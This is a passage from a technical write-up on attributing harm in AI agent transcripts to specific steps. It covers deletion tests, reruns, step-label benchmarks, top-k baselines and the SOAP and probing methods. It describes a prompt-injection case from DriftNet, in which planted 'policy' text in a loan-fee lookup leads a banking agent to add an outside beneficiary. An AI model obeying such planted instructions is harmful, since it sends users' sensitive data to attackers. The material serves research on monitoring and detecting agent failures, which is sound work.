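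AT2 in its original form wouldn't improve on the attention weights of a pooling model that has only one set of them. It would fit a single coefficient, and multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The developer could instead predict the measured effects from several features of each step, such as its weight, readout, contribution and position. This would be useful for models whose embeddings mix information between steps. It is unnecessary if the model embeds each step separately and has a linear scorer, because the removal formula already gives the exact effect.

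AT2 uses the measured effects of removing steps as ground truth, so any faults in the removals carry over into its scores. For example, a transcript with half its steps missing is less like a normal transcript than one missing a single step. AT2's scores are also additive, which hides how steps combine. For the three pairs in the table above, a linear fit to random half-removals would give both steps a score of 2 in every row. It would correctly identify both the genome request and the resistance query, and it would detect duplicated evidence that single deletions miss. But only pairwise deletion would show whether the model needed both steps or whether either one was enough.

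## Whether the highlighted step is where the harm began

A deletion test can confirm that a risk score depends on the highlighted step, but it can't show that the harm began there. In the office agent's run, the score depended on the administrator command at step 3, but the leak began at step 2, when the agent picked the wrong Dana. A better model could also miss step 2, because training on whole-transcript labels rewards a model for finding steps that predict a bad outcome. An email of salaries to an outside address probably predicts that better than the lookup two steps earlier.

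### Correcting a step and running the agent again

A deletion test changes only the record the model reads. To find out what caused the harm, the developer has to restore the agent and its environment to their state before the step, correct the action, and let the agent continue from there. Subramanian and colleagues did something close to this for conversations when they replaced a user turn and regenerated the later replies.

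One rerun is not enough, because agents often act differently on a second attempt. The office agent might pick the right Dana by luck, or notice the outside address before sending. The developer therefore needs two sets of reruns from the same point. One set keeps the original action $x_k$, the other uses the corrected action $x'_k$, and in both the agent chooses everything that follows. The effect of step $k$ on the harm is

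$$\Delta_k = P(\text{harm} \mid x_k) - P(\text{harm} \mid x'_k).$$

The table shows invented rerun results for the office agent next to the risk scores from the earlier deletion test, in which the full transcript scored 0.91.

| Step | Risk score without the step | Leaks in 10 reruns, original action | Leaks in 10 reruns, corrected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, takes the wrong Dana | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
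| 3, converts the file with administrator rights | 0.48 | 9 | 9 |
| 4, emails the file | 0.92 | 10 | 0 |

Step 3 has the largest effect on the score but none on the leak. Step 4 has a slightly larger effect on the leak than step 2, since the agent can still notice its mistake after step 2 but can't take back an email. Step 2 is still the decisive step, because the decisive step is defined as the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the outcome.

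The answer depends largely on what counts as a correction. Refusing the whole request at step 1 would have prevented the leak, but opening the minutes was not a mistake. The replacement step should be what a competent agent would have done at that point, which someone has to decide.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider reruns impractical in most settings because they need extra computation and an environment that the developer can simulate again from any step. With ten reruns for each of the two actions, testing every step of a 24-step run takes 480 partial runs of the agent, compared with 24 scorings for a deletion test. Testing only the highlighted step and one control step takes 40 partial runs, which is feasible for a sample of runs if the developer has a sandboxed copy of the environment.

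Some runs have no decisive step. If the office agent had also posted the salaries in a public channel, correcting either mistake alone would still have left a leak. Yeh and colleagues cite such compound errors as one reason for using a different definition.

### What different step labels mark

Researchers mostly compare predictions with step labels instead of rerunning agents. The labels are defined in different ways and would mark different steps of the office agent's run.

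| Label | What it marks | How many per run | Office agent's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the failure | One | Step 2 |
| First hazard step | The earliest action that would directly cause a concrete hazardous outcome | One | Step 4 |
| Risk steps | Every step at which the agent breaks a rule of safe execution | One or more | Step 2, step 4 or both |
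| Failure-contributing steps | Every wrong step that the agent never corrects and that contributes to the failure | One or more | Step 2, perhaps step 4 |
| Injection and hijacked steps | Where planted instructions enter, and which actions serve them | One injection, usually several hijacked | None |

The decisive-error label comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. It is the closest of these labels to the origin of the harm. However, Yeh and colleagues point out that annotators can neither obtain the ideal replacement action nor regenerate the run from it. The label is therefore a judgement about what a rerun would have shown.

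Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, built a guardrail that checks each action before the agent executes it, so they needed labels for the point where harm becomes immediate. They label the earliest action that crosses the safety boundary by itself, and it must pose a concrete hazard, not just look sensitive. If an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and then creates a public link, they label the creation of the link. When a transcript doesn't make the boundary clear, they exclude the run from their timing measurements.

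Even with these rules, annotators sometimes disagree about the exact step. On the three benchmarks without step labels, two annotators chose the same step in 79.6% to 88.1% of cases, and steps at most one apart in 89.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.1 had labelled the steps beforehand, so agreement might be lower among annotators who started without labels. A highlight that matched such labels 85% of the time would agree with them about as often as a second annotator does.

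A useful alarm can also come well before the labelled step. On a benchmark of slowly accumulating risks, Lin and colleagues' guardrail intervened before the first hazard in 96.3% of unsafe runs, by 3.63 steps on average. Nearly all of these interventions would be wrong if treated as guesses at the hazard step.

A run in *HINTBench* can have several risk steps, and the 430 risky runs contain 978, an average of 2.3 each. To make the synthetic runs, which are most of the benchmark, Wang and colleagues took safe runs, inserted one to three errors and rewrote the transcript around them, so they know where the errors are. They also kept only runs that all three annotators accepted, which removes many ambiguous cases that an auditor would meet in practice.

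The scoring also counts guesses up to three steps away as correct. In a run of 24 steps with one risk step, a random guess would pass 27% of the time, and more often with two or three risk steps. In the office agent's run, a guess of any step from 1 to 5 would count as finding the origin of the leak.

Yeh and colleagues label a step as failure-contributing if it contains a hallucination, a wrong tool call or an unhandled tool error, and the agent never corrects it. They don't require that fixing that step alone would have made the run succeed. Such labels are easier to assign, but a random guess is also more likely to be right. One random guess per run found a labelled step in 28.4% of their own failed runs and in 13.7% of the Who&When runs, which have only one correct answer each. Accuracies from the two kinds of benchmark are therefore not comparable.

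### One attack, two risky steps

*DriftNet* learns from the injection and hijacked labels in *AgentDrift*, a dataset of 12,536 synthetic runs of 3 to 11 steps. A third label marks planted instructions that the agent saw and resisted, and all other steps are labeled benign. Every step in the office agent's run would be labeled benign, since no attacker took part.

In a banking example from *DriftNet*, the agent looks up the fees for a loan at step 3, which is a sensible action. The result lists the fees, followed by a supposed policy that every application requires sending sensitive information to an outside address for verification. At step 4 the agent adds that address as a beneficiary. The injection label is on step 3 and the hijacked label is on step 4.

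Either step could be the risky one. Replacing the poisoned result with a clean one at step 3 would probably have prevented the harm, as would having the agent ignore the policy at step 4. Someone deciding which data source to block needs to see step 3, while someone repairing the agent or reversing its actions needs to see step 4, where the agent made its mistake. A benchmark that accepts only one of these steps will count a useful highlight of the other as an error.

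The ambiguity depends partly on how the developer divides the transcript into steps. *DriftNet* groups each action with the result it returned, so the planted text is in the same step as a harmless lookup. If each step instead paired a result with the next action, the planted text and the harmful action would be in the same step.

Training on whole-transcript labels would favour attention to step 4 here. The dataset has 5,536 runs in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions and 1,500 in which it resisted them. If only the first group is labelled risky, planted text appears in both risky and safe runs, but hijacked actions appear only in risky ones. An attention pooling model could then predict the labels well by giving most of the weight to hijacked actions and little to the step where the attack entered.

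*DriftNet* finds both the injection step and the hijacked steps almost perfectly on 775 attacked test runs. Its input is a sentence embedding of each step plus four features, which mainly record whether the action involves an email address outside the user's known contacts. A small transformer combines information across steps. One output classifies the run, and another gives each step one of the four labels. The model identified the exact injection step in 98.7% of the attacked runs. The average overlap between predicted and true hijacked steps (intersection divided by union) was 0.979.

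These results provide little evidence about attention pooling, because *DriftNet* classifies the run from a plain mean over the steps. Every step has the same pooling weight, so the weights can't highlight any of them. Its accuracy in locating attacks comes from the step labels, and shows how well attacks can be located with such labels in this dataset.

The dataset may also be easier than real logs. One language model wrote all the runs, and looking up which fictional user appears in a run can predict with 86% accuracy whether the run is compromised. The user's identity can be recovered from the text embeddings, though not from the four features. A developer could still use the same data to test attention by training a pooling model on the run labels alone and counting how often its largest weight falls on the injection step, on a hijacked step, or on neither.

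### What a highlight has to beat

The simplest measure for such a comparison is top-1 accuracy, the share of runs in which the highest-ranked step is the labelled one. Top-$k$ accuracy is the share in which the labelled step is among the $k$ highest. For $N$ runs, where run $i$ has $K_i$ steps, labelled step $t^*_i$ and highlighted steps $R_i$, it equals

$$\text{top-}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[t^*_i \in R_i],$$

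where $R_i$ holds the $k$ steps with the largest weights and the bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Random highlights would score the average of $k/K_i$ over the runs, or 1 for any run with no more than $k$ steps.

Top-$k$ accuracy is uninformative for large $k$ when runs are short. Who&When has an algorithm-generated subset of 126 runs with at most ten steps each, and a hand-crafted subset of 58 runs with 52 steps on average. Highlighting five steps at random would include the decisive error in at least half of the shorter runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) compares its own method, SOAP, with one from Yeh and colleagues that learns only from successful runs. On the shorter runs, SOAP has a top-1 accuracy of 47.6%, compared with 16.7% for the other method, but the gap in top-5 accuracy is much smaller, at 91.0% compared with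 86.5%.

AUC has a similar problem. The method of Yeh and colleagues reached an average AUC of 0.758 on Who&When, so the decisive error outranked a random other step about 76% of the time. At that rate, about 12 steps in a 50-step run would rank above the error. That ranking helps a reviewer who plans to read a quarter of the transcript, but not one who reads only the highlighted step.

Any method that claims to find where the harm began must also outperform rules that ignore the meaning of the transcript. In tests by Yeh and colleagues, choosing the first step found 11.5% of decisive errors. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* reports that choosing the longest step found 19.1% in the algorithm-generated runs and 19.5% in the hand-crafted ones. On the hand-crafted runs, GPT-4o did worse, finding 6.9% when it read the whole transcript at once and 13.8% when it went step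 by step. The longest-step rule is an especially important baseline for models that add up attention over tokens, because they are biased towards long steps.

A stronger position rule would find the most common place for errors in one set of labelled runs and always choose that place in another. Decisive errors tend to come early, on average at the fourth of about nine steps in the algorithm-generated runs and the sixteenth of 52 in the hand-crafted ones. In the datasets of Baidya and colleagues, the first turn that language models rated highly relevant to the failure came, on average, in the second half of the run. The tasks and labels differ, but the contrast is consistent with the clearest evidence of a failure usually coming after its cause.

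This also suggests reporting whether highlights that miss the labelled error tend to fall before or after it. If a risk model's highlights come a median of four steps after the error, a reviewer can learn to check earlier steps. If the highlights miss equally often in both directions, the reviewer can't tell from them which way to look.

### Later steps that look worse than the original error

After an error, an agent continues from a wrong premise, and the results can look worse than the error itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* calls this downstream contamination. In one of its examples, an agent writes code that loops over the result of a web search without checking that the search returned one. The code looks ordinary, but the next step is a long error message, so a method that scores steps separately selects the message rather than the code.

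SOAP tries to shift blame from later steps to earlier ones. It first gives every step a base error score using a frozen language model, either Qwen3.5-9B or an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It averages the model's internal states over each step's tokens to get one vector per step, and collects these vectors from a reference set of failed runs. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in which the vectors extend. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so these directions should mainly describe ordinary behaviour. The base score is the reciprocal of how strongly a new step's vector extends along a chosen group of these directions, so steps that fit the usual pattern poorly get high scores.

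It then adjusts the scores with the language model's own attention. While the model reads step $t$, it pays some attention to each earlier step $i$. SOAP keeps the earlier steps that receive the most and rescales their shares $d_{it}$ to sum to one. If $e_i$ is the base score of step $i$, its corrected score is

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} d_{it}\,e_t}{\sum_{t>i} d_{it}} ,$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. A step that no later step draws on keeps its base score.

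Suppose the office agent's five steps have base scores of 2, 5, 3, 6 and 3, so the email at step 4 ranks first. Each step then passes a fraction $\gamma = 0.6$ of its base score only to the earlier step it attends to most. The email attends most to the lookup at step 2, and the closing message attends most to the email. Step 2 rises to $5 + 0.6 \times 6 = 8.6$ and step 4 to $6 + 0.6 \times 3 = 7.8$, so step 2 now ranks first.

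The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent with Qwen3.5-9B. TraceElephant and CORRECT-ERROR are other benchmarks of failed runs with labelled decisive errors. Dashes mark baselines that the comparison doesn't include.

| Runs | Average steps | Random step | Longest step | Base score | With attention correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 8.7 | 12.10 | 19.05 | 39.15 | 47.62 |
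| Who&When, hand-crafted | 51.6 | 5.08 | 19.54 | 33.33 | 34.48 |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 20.5 | 8.58 | 10.08 | 33.33 | 35.66 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 29.3 | 5.16 | 11.59 | 21.01 | 23.19 |
| CORRECT-ERROR | 10.1 | – | – | 61.38 | 61.78 |

The correction gives a clear gain only on the algorithm-generated runs, where it finds about five more decisive errors per test set of 63. On the hand-crafted runs, it finds one more in total across three test sets of 29. On CORRECT-ERROR, where the figures are much more stable because there are more than a thousand test runs, the gain is 0.4 points. With the DeepSeek model, accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs rose from 38.62% to 45.50%, but on the hand-crafted runs the tuning procedure set $\gamma$ to zero, which switched the correction off.

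SOAP's gains may come only from picking earlier steps, where most decisive errors are. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* tests this with a rule that lowers each base score in proportion to the step's position. On the algorithm-generated runs, the rule reached 40.74% and averaging all later scores without attention reached 40.21%, both well below SOAP's 47.62%. On CORRECT-ERROR, the position rule reached 61.62%, about the same as SOAP.

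Accuracy was 47.62% when each step passed its score to a single earlier step, 41.80% when it could pass the score to two, and 40.21% with no limit, the same as without attention. In the example with the error message, the right answer was one step back. A rule that always passed the score to the immediately preceding step might therefore explain some of the gain, but the comparison didn't include that rule.

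SOAP's attention also differs from attention pooling in that it comes from inside a frozen language model not trained to assess failures, and it links pairs of steps instead of weighting single ones. SOAP's results therefore can't show that a large pooling weight marks the origin of a failure. If anything, they suggest that the highlighted step is likely to be a later symptom, and that one should search backwards from it.

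SOAP also needs some step labels. The reference set has none, but the developer uses decisive-error labels on 20% of the runs to choose the layer, the group of directions, the attention layers, $\gamma$ and the number of earlier steps to keep. The earliest attention layers worked best for Qwen on the algorithm-generated runs, and late ones worked best for DeepSeek, so a new model would need its own tuning. After the directions from the reference set were replaced with random ones and the settings tuned again, accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs was still 33.33%. Much of the performance must therefore come from other sources, such as the overall size of the step vectors, the correction and the tuning.

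### Whether the step vectors identify the failing step

If a step's embedding contains no sign that the step was the decisive error, no weighting can reliably pick it out. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, looked for such signs in seven small language models. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each model's internal state at the last token of each step, to separate decisive errors from all other steps in Who&When. They then predicted that the step with the highest probe score was the decisive error.

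The probes found the decisive error in 36.5% to 47.6% of the algorithm-generated runs, depending on the model, and in 17.9% to 28.6% of the hand-crafted ones. When the researchers asked the same models to name the step, the models found it in 11.1% to 23.8% of the algorithm-generated runs and 3.6% to 17.9% of the hand-crafted ones, even with the best prompt for each model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about the failure than appears in their answers.

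Larger models did better without probes. GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of the 63 algorithm-generated test runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of the 28 hand-crafted ones. With so few runs, a difference of a few points could be chance, but the probes clearly have no general advantage over asking a strong model.

Some of the probes' success may come from the position of the steps. A language model's internal state can encode how far into the text it has read, and a probe could learn that decisive errors tend to occur around the fourth step. Zheng and colleagues give no random or position baseline. Random guesses were right in 12.1% and 5.1% of cases on SOAP's test sets from the same benchmark, so the probes probably do better than chance. Testing a probe given only the step's number and the length of the run would show how much of the original probes' accuracy comes from position.

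A risk model's readout, like the probe score, is a linear function of the step embedding, but it is trained on labels for whole runs. The probe had step labels and still missed more than half of the decisive errors. It might have done better with more labelled runs, so its accuracy isn't a firm upper limit. But if a risk model uses similar embeddings, then without evidence from labelled runs, a developer shouldn't expect readouts trained on weaker labels to find the origin more often than the probe did.

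Zheng and colleagues also measured how often each attention head gave the most attention to the decisive error just before the model answered. They kept up to five of the best heads, combined their votes to choose a step, and strengthened that step in the model's output. The models then named the right step in 22.2% to 38.1% of the algorithm-generated runs, and did better than with any of the prompts. Some attention patterns inside a language model therefore carry information about the decisive error. But the researchers needed step labels to find those heads, and an attention pooling model trained only on whole-transcript labels has not had its attention selected in this way.
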